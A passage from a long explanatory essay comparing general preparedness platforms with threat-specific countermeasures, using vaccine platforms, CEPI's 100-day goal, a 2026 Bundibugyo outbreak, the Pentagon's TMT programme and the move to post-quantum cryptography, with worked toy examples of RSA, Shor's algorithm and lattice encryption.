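| Queensland | Protein | Molecular clamp | Unknown | Never |

The trials took place in different countries and involved different variants, so small differences in efficacy mean little. Without the new platforms, the world would probably still have had some vaccine by the end of 2020, but the platforms made a much better one possible by then. They also provided an alternative in case killed-virus vaccines failed. Such vaccines do not work for every disease and, as the RSV vaccine showed, can do harm.

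### How many deaths did the vaccines prevent?

The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented comes from Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London, who in 2022 published a model of the first year of vaccination in 185 countries. They fitted the model to the deaths that had occurred, then ran it again without vaccines. Their estimate was 14.4 million when they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths and 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, which include people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis.

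The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, which is unlikely. If deaths had kept rising, many people would have stayed at home and some governments would have brought back restrictions, so part of the vaccines' benefit was greater freedom rather than fewer deaths. Many poorer countries have incomplete death records, so their excess deaths are also estimates.

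In 2025 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues made more cautious assumptions about how many people the virus would have killed without vaccines, and estimated that vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths by the end of 2024. The two studies' estimates are very far apart, and the true number could well lie between them, but by either estimate the vaccines saved millions of lives.

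Not all of this is due to the new platforms. Sinopharm's vaccine and a similar one from another Chinese company, Sinovac, accounted for nearly half of all doses given by October 2021.

### What the platforms could not supply

Neither Moderna nor BioNTech had ever brought a product to market. Governments helped by ordering hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which went further than Project BioShield's original promise to pay on delivery. There were still shortages. Pfizer had to halve its 2020 target of 100 million doses, partly because it could not get enough raw materials.

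Rich countries bought most of the early supply. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines fairly, delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for 2021. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Watson's team estimated that if every low-income country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of its people, vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in those countries. Pfizer's vaccine also had to be stored at about −70°C at first, and many hospitals did not have freezers that cold.

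Protection against infection was brief. In England, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine were about 65 per cent effective against symptomatic illness from the Omicron variant in the first month, but only about 9 per cent effective after six months. Protection against severe disease lasted considerably longer. Manufacturers could update the mRNA sequence, but the virus had usually changed again by the time they had tested and distributed a new version.

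The speed of development also reduced some people's trust in the vaccines. In September 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of American adults would probably or definitely accept a COVID-19 vaccine, down from 72 per cent in May. About three-quarters thought the government was likely to approve one before fully understanding whether it was safe and effective. The earlier research, done over many years, was a good answer to that worry, but few people had heard of it.

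### CEPI and the 100-day goal

Governments and charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) at Davos in January 2017 to pay for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. They were responding to the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Canadian scientists had an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys in 2005, but human trials did not begin until 2014. By the time those trials showed that the vaccine worked, the epidemic was nearly over.

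Before COVID-19, CEPI had funded Oxford's MERS vaccine and the vaccine platforms at CureVac and the University of Queensland. One of the three succeeded in 2020. CEPI had not funded BioNTech, whose vaccine became the first mRNA vaccine to win approval. Even specialist funders could not tell in 2019 which platform would work best, which is a good reason to fund several at once.

In 2021 CEPI set the goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, and the G7 countries endorsed it that June. In 2020 Moderna took 66 days to reach its first volunteer, which would leave 34 days for all the testing in people, too few for a conventional efficacy trial. To meet the goal, developers would have to test a vaccine against a related virus in advance, change the sequence when the new virus appears, and persuade regulators to accept antibody measurements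 in place of counts of who fell ill. The goal therefore depends at least as much on preparing for particular virus families as on having a fast platform.

DARPA took an early interest in the field, and in August 2026 the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announced a study with CEPI and RAND Europe of how defence and public health organisations could work together towards the goal.

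### The American cuts, and an outbreak in 2026

On 5 August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 BARDA-funded mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the money should go to safer and broader methods, including vaccines made from whole killed viruses. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad condemned the decision as a reversal of scientific progress that endangers millions of people.

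Protection against infection fades quickly, as Kennedy says, but this is a weak reason to abandon the mRNA platform. Protection against severe disease is what keeps people alive, and the killed-virus vaccines of 2020 were generally less effective than the mRNA ones. Sinopharm's success is a fair argument for keeping the older method available as well, but not for relying on it.

Other parts of the American government have been more supportive of mRNA vaccines. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that an FDA advisory panel unanimously supported Moderna's influenza vaccine. However, NIAID, whose scientists helped to design the two-proline spike, has told staff to remove language about biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

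The platforms faced another test when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, on 15 May 2026. Scientists had identified the virus in 2007, but no vaccine had been approved. Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026) reports that Oxford put a Bundibugyo gene into its adenovirus and went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks. The university announced the first injection on 24 July, 70 days after the outbreak was declared.

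By 13 September the outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Oxford's vaccine entered an efficacy trial in the eastern city of Bunia on 30 November. By then there had been more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026).

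That was 199 days after the declaration. Moderna and Pfizer took exactly as long in 2020 to get from the sequence to their large trials, and CEPI's target for the whole process is about half that. The comparison is a little unfair to the Bundibugyo researchers, who are working in a much poorer region with far fewer trial sites. But it suggests that a fast platform cannot make up for nineteen years in which nobody took a Bundibugyo vaccine through early human trials.

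Manufacturing has gone better. The Serum Institute of India has already made about 620,000 doses, so health workers could start using the vaccine soon after a good result. The trial offers vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients, and since October it has also been testing the older Canadian Ebola vaccine to see whether that protects against the related virus. An mRNA vaccine from Moderna is due to join next. CEPI is paying for its development, and the donors to CEPI's Bundibugyo programme include the US State Department.

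## General capacity or a countermeasure for each threat

When Bundibugyo virus began spreading in May 2026, a stockpiled vaccine would have been more useful than any platform for developing one. Nobody had made a Bundibugyo vaccine because the virus seemed too rare. According to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*, researchers had prioritised its relative, the Ebola virus, which had caused most earlier outbreaks.

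A countermeasure built for a specific threat is ready at once, but it only works against a threat that somebody foresaw. General capacity can also be used against unforeseen threats, but it takes time to produce a defence and won't be able to handle some threats. Cryptographers face a similar choice between replacing one encryption method and building crypto-agility, the ability to replace any method quickly.

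### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. Suppose a government lists ten threats, each with a 2 per cent chance of striking in the next decade and a cost of $100 billion if it does. The expected loss is $2 billion per threat, or $20 billion in total.

The government could buy ten specific countermeasures at $0.5 billion each, which avert 90 per cent of the losses:

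20 × 0.9 − 5 = a net gain of $13 billion

Or it could build a platform for $3 billion. The platform works against seven threats in ten and, because it acts late, averts only 60 per cent of the losses from those seven:

20 × 0.7 × 0.6 − 3 = a net gain of $5.4 billion

The specific countermeasures win easily, as long as the list is complete. Now suppose that threats missing from the list are, taken together, as likely and as costly as the listed ones. They add another $20 billion of expected losses. The specific countermeasures do nothing about these, so their gain is still $13 billion, while the platform's gain rises:

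40 × 0.7 × 0.6 − 3 = a net gain of $13.8 billion

The platform is now slightly ahead, but it stays ahead only if unlisted threats are at least about 90 per cent as likely as listed ones, and nobody knows how to measure that. The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on BioShield's original list, but one case is weak evidence of how likely unlisted threats are.

The 60 per cent figure depends on how long the platform takes to deliver a countermeasure. Suppose each threat does its harm evenly over 250 days, and the countermeasure prevents all harm from the day it arrives. If it arrives after 100 days, CEPI's target for a pandemic vaccine, it prevents 150/250 of the harm, or 60 per cent.

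| Delay | Losses averted, where the platform works | Platform's gain if the list is complete | Platform's gain if unlisted threats are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $11.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 50 days | 80% | $8.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| 100 days | 60% | $5.4 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 107 days | 57% | $5.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
| 150 days | 40% | $2.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
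| 200 days | 20% | −$0.2 billion | $2.6 billion |

The specific countermeasures gain $13 billion in every row. If unlisted threats are equally likely, the platform gains more only if it takes less than about 107 days, so it loses its advantage if it is just a week late. If the list is complete, the specific countermeasures gain more than even an instant platform, because the platform misses three threats in ten.

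The speed of the threat matters just as much. With a 100-day delay, the platform could still avert 87 per cent of the harm if it lasted 750 days, but none if it were over in a week. Real epidemics tend to start slowly, so the first weeks of delay usually allow less harm than this example suggests, and later weeks allow more.

The government could also buy the platform and a few countermeasures. Once it has the platform, a countermeasure against a threat that the platform can't handle still averts $1.8 billion of losses for $0.5 billion. Against a threat that the platform can handle, a countermeasure only raises the share of losses averted from 60 to 90 per cent, which is worth $0.6 billion, barely more than it costs. If unlisted threats are equally likely, the platform and three well-chosen countermeasures would cost $4.5 billion and gain $17.7 billion. This is better than either plan and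 cheaper than buying all ten countermeasures, but the government would have to know in advance which threats the platform will miss.

The list is less valuable against an enemy who adapts. Suppose it is complete at first, but half of all attackers respond to the countermeasures by choosing a weapon that isn't on it. Listed threats then account for $10 billion of expected losses, and the countermeasures avert $9 billion of that. They avert none of the $10 billion in expected losses from unlisted weapons. After the $5 billion cost, the gain is $4 billion, less than the platform's $5.4 billion. Attackers could also look for weapons the platform can't handle, though they would first have to find out what those are.

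### The Pentagon tries to cover everything

American defence planners worried about such attackers. The Pentagon had traditionally developed a separate defence against each organism or toxin it selected, a strategy known as "one bug, one drug". According to Defense Media Network, advances in genetic engineering made it more likely that an enemy could create new biological weapons. The Pentagon's 2006 defence review therefore committed $1.5 billion to broad-spectrum countermeasures, which work against several threats at once.

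This became the Transformational Medical Technologies Initiative (TMT). Its staff were to sequence the genomes of likely biological weapons, explore new drug technologies, and develop drugs that would each treat several infections, especially haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola and Marburg.

The next year President Bush made a similar mixture national policy. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-18* (2007) set out two tiers of work. In the first, agencies would use proven methods to develop countermeasures against selected agents, such as anthrax. In the second, they would build a flexible capability for threats such as new natural diseases and engineered organisms. In Relias Media's *Dark vision*, Rajeev Venkayya, then the White House's biodefence adviser, defended starting with the familiar agents. He called them "low-hanging fruit" because the dangers already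 existed and scientists knew how to work on them.

That was a reasonable order, but the second tier had no equivalent of BioShield's guaranteed market. ASPR notes that BioShield can still pay only for products against formally identified threats, so a company with a method that might work against any threat would have to aim it at one of those.

TMT's best test came in 2009, when H1N1 swine flu began to spread. In May, TMT gave a contract to AVI BioPharma, a small company that made antisense drugs. These are short pieces of genetic material that bind to a pathogen's genes and block them, so a company can target a new virus by changing the drug's sequence. Check Hayden's *Pentagon Retreats from Biological Attacks Protection Initiative* reports that AVI had made a flu drug and tested it in ferrets within months. Some Pentagon staff were unhappy because the health department was already funding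 a lot of influenza research.

The rest of the results were disappointing. By September 2011 three of the programme's drugs had reached clinical trials, but none of its antibiotics had. All three drugs came from AVI, which had never had a drug approved, and each was designed for a single pathogen. Bender (2011) reported that the programme had fallen short of its main goal after five years and $1 billion, and that the Pentagon would spend the next billion on better ways to identify mutant viruses. By September the Pentagon was breaking up the programme and moving parts into other projects.

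Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, told Check Hayden that the Pentagon was "wasting tonnes of money". David Hough, who managed TMT, replied that if an engineered or unfamiliar germ started killing people, "we think we can respond to that".

They were judging two different kinds of general capacity. A broad-spectrum drug can be stockpiled and ready on the first day, even for a disease nobody has listed. TMT promised such drugs and didn't deliver them. A platform has to make something new each time. The flu exercise is some evidence that TMT had a platform, but only of its speed, because nobody had shown that the flu drug worked in people. Five years was also a short time to judge the programme, since Karikó and Weissman published their discovery about modified mRNA fifteen years before anyone authorised a vaccine that used it.

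### The review that followed swine flu

Swine flu exposed the same problem in civilian biodefence. Manufacturers made and tested a vaccine in record time, but most Americans could not get it until the virus had spread widely. The virus grew slowly in the traditional production process and yielded few doses. In December 2009 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered a review of the whole system.

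HHS's *The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Review* (2010) recommended a gradual shift from stockpiling countermeasures against particular threats to building platforms with many uses. It did not propose abandoning the list. It found that most companies developing countermeasures were small and had little experience of trials, manufacturing or regulation, which had also been VaxGen's problem. The main proposals were:

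- manufacturing centres that would help such companies in normal times and make vaccines in an emergency;
- teams at the FDA to find and solve scientific problems early in a product's development;
- an independent investment firm to back new technologies.

Wechsler put the cost of the whole strategy at $2 billion. GAO later found that HHS had begun work on most of the recommendations but had no adequate plan for monitoring them. In 2012 the group of federal agencies responsible for countermeasures, PHEMCE (2012), adopted investment criteria that favoured both the most significant threats and approaches that might protect against several. The criteria satisfied both sides of the argument but did not specify how to divide the money.

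The balance has since moved towards general capacity. ASPR's 2026 budget plan attributes about 65 per cent of the estimated need for 2025 to 2029 to emerging diseases and work on multiple threats. That share overstates the shift, because it includes $15.65 billion for pandemic influenza, the largest item for any single threat. Work that isn't tied to one threat accounts for $22.46 billion of the $66.9 billion total, or about a third.

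### One virus from each family

Barney Graham, a vaccine scientist who helped design the two-proline spike at NIAID, and his colleagues proposed a middle course called the prototype-pathogen approach. Viruses in the same family tend to have similar structures and ways of entering cells, so researchers who study one closely should have a head start on its relatives, including undiscovered ones.

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's former director, explains the method in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*:

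1. Choose the seven or eight virus families most likely to cause an epidemic.
2. Make a vaccine against a prototype virus from each, and run a small trial to check that it produces the right immune response.
3. When a new virus from one of these families appears, adjust the vaccine to match it.
4. Rely on the earlier small trial and go straight to testing whether the new vaccine prevents disease.

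In the worked example, this would shorten the platform's delay and might increase the number of threats it can handle. The best evidence for the approach comes from COVID-19, when scientists could copy a change they had already made to the MERS spike protein. Nipah virus, which causes regular outbreaks and can pass between people, is another candidate. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* argues that ways of stabilising Nipah's proteins could also work for its relatives. A company selling only a Nipah vaccine would earn nothing from that wider benefit, so the research needs public money.

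Experts disagree about how many pathogen families to study. In 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI called for research on entire families of pathogens that infect people, whatever their apparent pandemic risk, as *Public health round-up* reports. Adalja and Inglesby (2025), in *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential*, would concentrate on those of the 25 viral families infecting humans that can spread widely through the air and lack good vaccines or treatments. They leave out the poxviruses, arguing that existing vaccines and antivirals protect against several members of the family. The smallpox vaccine worked against mpox, but the antiviral tecovirimat failed in trials, which suggests they were too confident about antivirals.

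A shorter list is cheaper and makes sense if the aim is to prevent another COVID-19. But it would probably exclude Ebola and its relatives, despite the death toll from Bundibugyo, because they spread mainly through contact with body fluids.

The Bundibugyo outbreak was also a good opportunity to try the fourth step, since there was already a licensed vaccine against the related Ebola virus. Scientists still started with a small safety trial. Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* describes Oxford's plan to test its vaccine in 50 healthy adults. Of the 199 days between the declaration of the outbreak and the vaccine's efficacy trial, 129 came after the first injection. The prototype approach is mainly meant to skip those 129 days.

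The response to Marburg virus, another relative of Ebola, shows how much time earlier trials can save. The Sabin Vaccine Institute already had an experimental vaccine in advanced development when Ethiopia confirmed an outbreak on 14 November 2025. According to ASPR, a trial began there on 8 December, 24 days later. It vaccinated 527 people and then stopped because there were no new cases, so it could not show whether the vaccine worked.

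However, a vaccine that already exists isn't always quick to test. Ervebo, the licensed Ebola vaccine, needed no development, but it did need a trial, because a vaccine against one virus doesn't necessarily protect against its relatives. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) dates Ervebo's first use in the trial to 26 October, 164 days after the declaration. A good part of the delay therefore came from deciding what to test and organising the trial, which more laboratory work on prototypes would not have shortened.

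Fauci also doubts the 100-day goal because he thinks making enough vaccine for everyone would take longer, though researchers might have good evidence by then that it works. Production on that scale needs factories, which a library of prototypes doesn't provide.

American support for this work is also uncertain. NIH, NIAID's parent agency, funds a network studying prototypes from nine virus families. But NIAID has reorganised its research and no longer treats biodefence and pandemic preparedness as a main programme area. ASPR warns that, as a result, its figures for NIH overestimate the relevant work.

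### Is general capacity always the better early investment?

The 2013 objection to early work on AI was aimed at narrow countermeasures, but there are three problems with concluding from this that people preparing early should always build general capacity.

General capacity decays unless people use it. One of the manufacturing centres that HHS set up after the 2010 review was a factory in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of BioThrax. The government had paid to keep the factory on standby, but its workforce had little experience of large-scale production when it began making both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic. In early 2021 ingredients from one vaccine contaminated the other and ruined about 15 million doses.

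Regular production is one remedy. BARDA plans to pay for annual production runs that would both test its rapid-response platforms and add to the stockpile. The RAF's exercises at Biggin Hill similarly gave its controllers years of practice before the bombers came. But practice costs money every year, so the $3 billion platform in the example would need an annual budget on top of its purchase price.

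General capacity is also hard to evaluate. An auditor can count the doses in a warehouse and check their expiry dates, but nobody could count TMT's achievements that way, which is partly why Hough and Osterholm disagreed so completely about the programme. Rehearsals help, but they mostly measure how fast a team can make a product, not whether it works. This matters more for early work, because the capacity may be gone for decades before anyone finds out.

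The third problem is that nerve agents can kill within minutes, so even a platform that took a day would be too late. The United States instead keeps containers of antidote around the country, and ASPR says more than 90 per cent of the population is within an hour of one. An hour is too long for people who have inhaled a large dose, so BARDA is also paying for needle-free injectors that would make it easier to give the antidote on the spot.

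## Building post-quantum cryptography before quantum computers

Better encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded, so cryptographers have tried to replace the vulnerable methods before anyone can break them with a quantum computer. Unlike Britain's air planners and the Asilomar biologists, they have known exactly how the attack would work since 1994.

### How public-key encryption works

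In older kinds of encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they need a safe way to share it first. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, removes that need. The receiver creates two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. Web browsers use public-key methods to agree on a temporary shared key with a website, then use that key to encrypt the rest of the connection.

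RSA, the best-known method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies 3 by 11 and publishes the result, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

The private exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore calculate the private exponent. A typical real key uses a 617-digit number instead of 33, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

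A digital signature uses the keys the other way round. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the private exponent and gets a remainder of 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the public exponent, 3, and check that the remainder is 4. Computers use signatures to confirm that a software update came from its maker, so someone who worked out the maker's private key could send malicious updates that looked genuine.

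Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs with shorter keys. The owner starts from a public point on a curve, uses a special rule to add it to itself a secret number of times, and publishes the resulting point. The calculation is quick, but working back to the secret number is extremely slow.

### What Shor's algorithm would do

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a pattern that repeats. For 33, it could go like this:

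1. Choose a number, such as 5, and find the remainders when 5, 5², 5³ and so on are divided by 33. They are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the same ten again.
2. Halve the length of the pattern to get 5, and look up the fifth remainder, which is 23.
3. Subtract 1 and add 1, to get 22 and 24. The first shares the factor 11 with 33, and the second shares the factor 3.

This works because 33 divides 5¹⁰ − 1, which equals (5⁵ − 1) × (5⁵ + 1), so each prime factor of 33 must divide one of those two numbers. Some starting choices fail, in which case one tries another.

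An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the pattern, which for a real key may be a number with hundreds of digits. *A Survey on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) identifies finding this length as the quantum part of the algorithm. A quantum computer's basic units, called qubits, can represent a vast number of exponents at once. The quantum Fourier transform then makes the answers that don't fit the pattern mostly cancel out. The machine returns a single answer, from which an ordinary computer can often calculate the length. Gerjuoy (2004), in *Shor's Factoring Algorithm and Modern Cryptography*, shows that factoring a large number generally takes many runs, though each is about twice as likely to succeed as usually claimed.

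The same approach recovers the secret number in elliptic-curve cryptography. Shared-key encryption is much more resistant to quantum attacks. The best known quantum attack on AES-128, a common shared-key method, still needs about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). At a billion steps a second, that would take more than 500 years.

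Defenders could therefore leave most shared-key encryption alone and concentrate on replacing RSA and elliptic curves. They could also check on paper whether Shor's algorithm would break a proposed replacement, decades before anyone could run the algorithm on a real key. Passing this check does not prove that a replacement is safe. Żarski and colleagues point out that "quantum-resistant" only means that nobody knows of an efficient quantum attack.

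### From McEliece to the 2024 standards

Two of the replacements did not begin as defences against quantum computers, and one of them is older than the threat. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed an encryption method in which the sender deliberately adds errors to a message, and only someone who knows the hidden structure of an error-correcting code can remove them. Few people used it because its public keys are very large, at least a quarter of a megabyte in the modern version. NTRU, which three mathematicians presented in 1996, had much smaller keys.

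Researchers held the first PQCrypto workshop, on encryption that would survive quantum computers, in Leuven in 2006, twelve years after Shor's discovery. Governments and companies took little interest until August 2015, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant methods. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) correctly expected the announcement to greatly stimulate the field, but found its wording and timing peculiar. Some people suspected that the NSA had secretly broken existing encryption, or that it wanted to mislead Russia and China. A more mundane theory was that the agency was thinking of government departments, which take a very long time to change their encryption.

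The security expert Bruce Schneier had guessed that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (2015), he abandoned that guess because the NSA was acting as if they would come much sooner, and he advised everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography over the next decade or so. An official announcement therefore triggered the change, and experts trusted it partly because they assumed the agency knew more than they did.

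In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements. It received 82 from 25 countries and accepted 69 as complete. NIST published them all so that anyone could try to break them, and narrowed the field over several rounds. The NIST standards of August 2024 came from this contest:

| Standard | Name in the contest | Job | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Kyber | Agreeing on a shared key | Lattices |
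| ML-DSA | Dilithium | Signatures | Lattices |
| SLH-DSA | SPHINCS+ | Signatures, as a backup | Hash functions |

### Hiding a secret in small errors

Lattice schemes rely on the fact that equations become hard to solve when the answers are slightly wrong. Suppose the receiver has two secret numbers, x = 7 and y = 20, and publishes a list of approximate equations that includes these two:

31x + 12y ≈ 54

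60x + 9y ≈ 96

The arithmetic wraps round at 101, like a clock with 101 hours, and each answer is wrong by 1. To send a bit, the sender adds some of the equations. Adding these two gives 91x + 21y ≈ 49. To send a 0, the sender transmits 91, 21 and 49. To send a 1, the sender adds 50 to the last number and transmits 91, 21 and 99.

The receiver knows x and y, so they can work out that 91x + 21y is really 47. If the last number is 49, the difference is 2, which is close to 0. If it is 99, the difference is 52, which is close to 50. The errors are small enough that the receiver can still tell the two cases apart.

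Without the errors, an eavesdropper could solve for x and y by school algebra. The errors prevent this because each step of the algebra multiplies and combines them until they swamp the answer. Two unknowns are still easy to find by trial and error, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512. Lattice cryptography gets its name from a geometric version of the problem, in which the attacker has to find a nearby point on a regular grid, or lattice, in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM keeps its keys small by giving its equations a regular structure, and that structure might also help an attacker.

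Hash-based signatures need fewer assumptions. A hash function turns any message into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find a message that produces a given string. To prepare to sign one bit, the owner picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. The owner then signs a 0 by revealing the first secret or a 1 by revealing the second. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published hash, but only the owner could have produced the secret.

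Each pair of secrets is safe to use only once, so SLH-DSA organises a huge supply of them under one short public key. This design makes its signatures large. The shortest take up nearly 8,000 bytes, compared with about 2,400 for ML-DSA and 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. NIST adopted SLH-DSA in case someone breaks ML-DSA, since the two rely on different mathematics.

### Mosca's rule for when to start

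Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to begin. NCC Group's *Post-quantum cryptography overview* (2016) sets out the three numbers it needs:

- x, the number of years the data must stay secret;
- y, the number of years the move to new encryption will take;
- z, the number of years until someone has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption.

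If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years and replacing its encryption takes 8 years. In the simplest case, it keeps using the old method until the last day. Data it sends at the end of year 8 must stay secret until year 18, so a quantum computer able to break the old encryption could expose that data if it arrives before then.

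| Years until the machine exists | When the organisation should start | Data at risk if it starts today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 years ago | Everything from 5 years ago until the end of year 8 |
| 10 | 8 years ago | Everything from today until the end of year 8 |
| 15 | 3 years ago | Everything from the end of year 5 to the end of year 8 |
| 18 | Today | None |
| 25 | Within 7 years | None |

The first term matters because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If nobody could record the data, the organisation would only have to finish migrating before a quantum computer arrived, and with 15 years to go it could wait another 7 before starting.

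Many signatures are safe until a quantum computer exists, because someone who forges a login in 2040 can't use it to log in in 2026. But a car or a satellite may check its software updates against a public key that its maker installed decades earlier, and such keys need replacing well in advance. Replacing key exchange is more urgent, but fortunately it is also easier. Żarski and colleagues found that organisations can already do it at little cost, while signatures remain difficult to replace.

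Applying the rule requires a date for the machine, and nobody has one. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, instead estimated a one in seven chance that someone could break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. On those figures, the organisation in the example was already late in 2015. If it had started that year, it would have finished in 2023, and its last vulnerable data would have had to stay secret until 2033, when the machine would more likely than not exist.

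At the end of 2026, nobody had a quantum computer that could break RSA. The largest had at most a few thousand qubits, and breaking RSA would take hundreds of thousands, even though estimates of the number needed had fallen sharply. This doesn't show that Mosca was wrong, since he gave such a machine only a one-in-seven chance of existing by 2026. If nothing else has changed, ruling out those early years should lower his forecast for 2031 from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent. For such a machine to exist by then, the number of qubits would have to grow more than a hundredfold in five years, and the machines would also have to become much more reliable.

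### Was the work premature?

Some researchers doubted that anyone would ever build a quantum computer able to break encryption. *Why quantum computing is hard* (2013) pointed out that physicists had factored 15 on a quantum computer in 2001 and, after another decade of heavy funding, had still not factored a larger number.

Larger records followed, but *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) shows that they can be matched with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. Many of the records depended on choosing numbers that are unusually easy to factor. One experiment that factored 143 had also factored 3,599, 11,663 and 56,153 without the researchers noticing. The factors of these three numbers (59 × 61, 107 × 109 and 233 × 241) are so close together that anyone can find them by taking the square root and looking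 nearby. Real RSA keys avoid such close factors. Schneier (2025) reports in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* that Gutmann puts the largest number a quantum computer has legitimately factored at 35.

The sceptics are right that these factoring records are almost useless for predicting when RSA will be broken, but that also makes them poor evidence that it won't be. Factoring even a modest number requires thousands of steps without an uncorrected error, so the largest number factored could stay tiny for years and then grow quickly once error correction works on a large scale.

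A better argument for waiting is that the money could have gone towards fixing weaknesses that attackers were already using. Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* counters that people can remove malware or patch a bug once they find it, but replacing the encryption that a whole system relies on takes many years.

How early the work was depends on the forecast. Suppose Schneier's abandoned guess was right and the machine will arrive between 2045 and 2055. The organisation in the example could then wait until 2027, or even 2037, to start replacing its encryption. But it would need a new standard first, and NIST took eight years to produce one, so the contest had to begin by 2019 if the machine arrives in 2045, or by 2029 if it arrives in 2055. The contest began in 2016, so even on Schneier's guess it may have been only three years early.

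### Rainbow and SIKE

Cryptographers got plenty of feedback from the contest without a quantum computer, because many of the entries failed against attacks run on ordinary computers. NIST posted the 69 entries in December 2017, and people had attacked eight of them by the end of the month, according to *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020). The most embarrassing failures came in 2022.

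Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's contest. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations that are easy to solve only for someone who knows their hidden structure. Cryptographers studied attacks on it in the early 2000s, and by 2008 its security seemed settled. The contest revived their interest. After new attacks in the second round, Rainbow's designers increased its key size slightly. In the third round, Ward Beullens found attacks that made it about a million times easier to break, and the designers replied that it still met NIST's requirements.

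Beullens then found a much simpler attack, described in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. It relies on a random guess that has about a one in fifteen chance of being useful. Testing each guess took a laptop about three and a half hours, so finding the private key took 53 hours on average. This was for the smallest version from the second round. He estimated that the slightly larger finalist would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop, which is still far too little for a scheme meant to resist every computer on Earth.

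SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, had attractively small keys. It grew out of a 2011 proposal in which each user takes a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. Castryck and Decru (2023) note in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round on 5 July 2022. They published their attack 25 days later.

Each SIKE user also had to publish the positions of certain points, a requirement that had always worried researchers. Castryck and Decru used these points and a theorem from 1997 to test guesses at a small part of the private key without knowing the rest. In the smallest version of SIKE, the key has 137 digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Guessing them all at once would involve 3¹³⁷ possibilities, but testing each digit separately takes only about 400 guesses.

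The attack broke that version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and the strongest version in less than 21 hours, according to *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post on NIST's public forum. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) showed that the attack could also solve a smaller puzzle, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, called the result "legitimate, and very impressive" and mentioned a change that might save the scheme. Within two weeks, another paper described an attack that appeared to break the changed version too.

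### Did the contest work?

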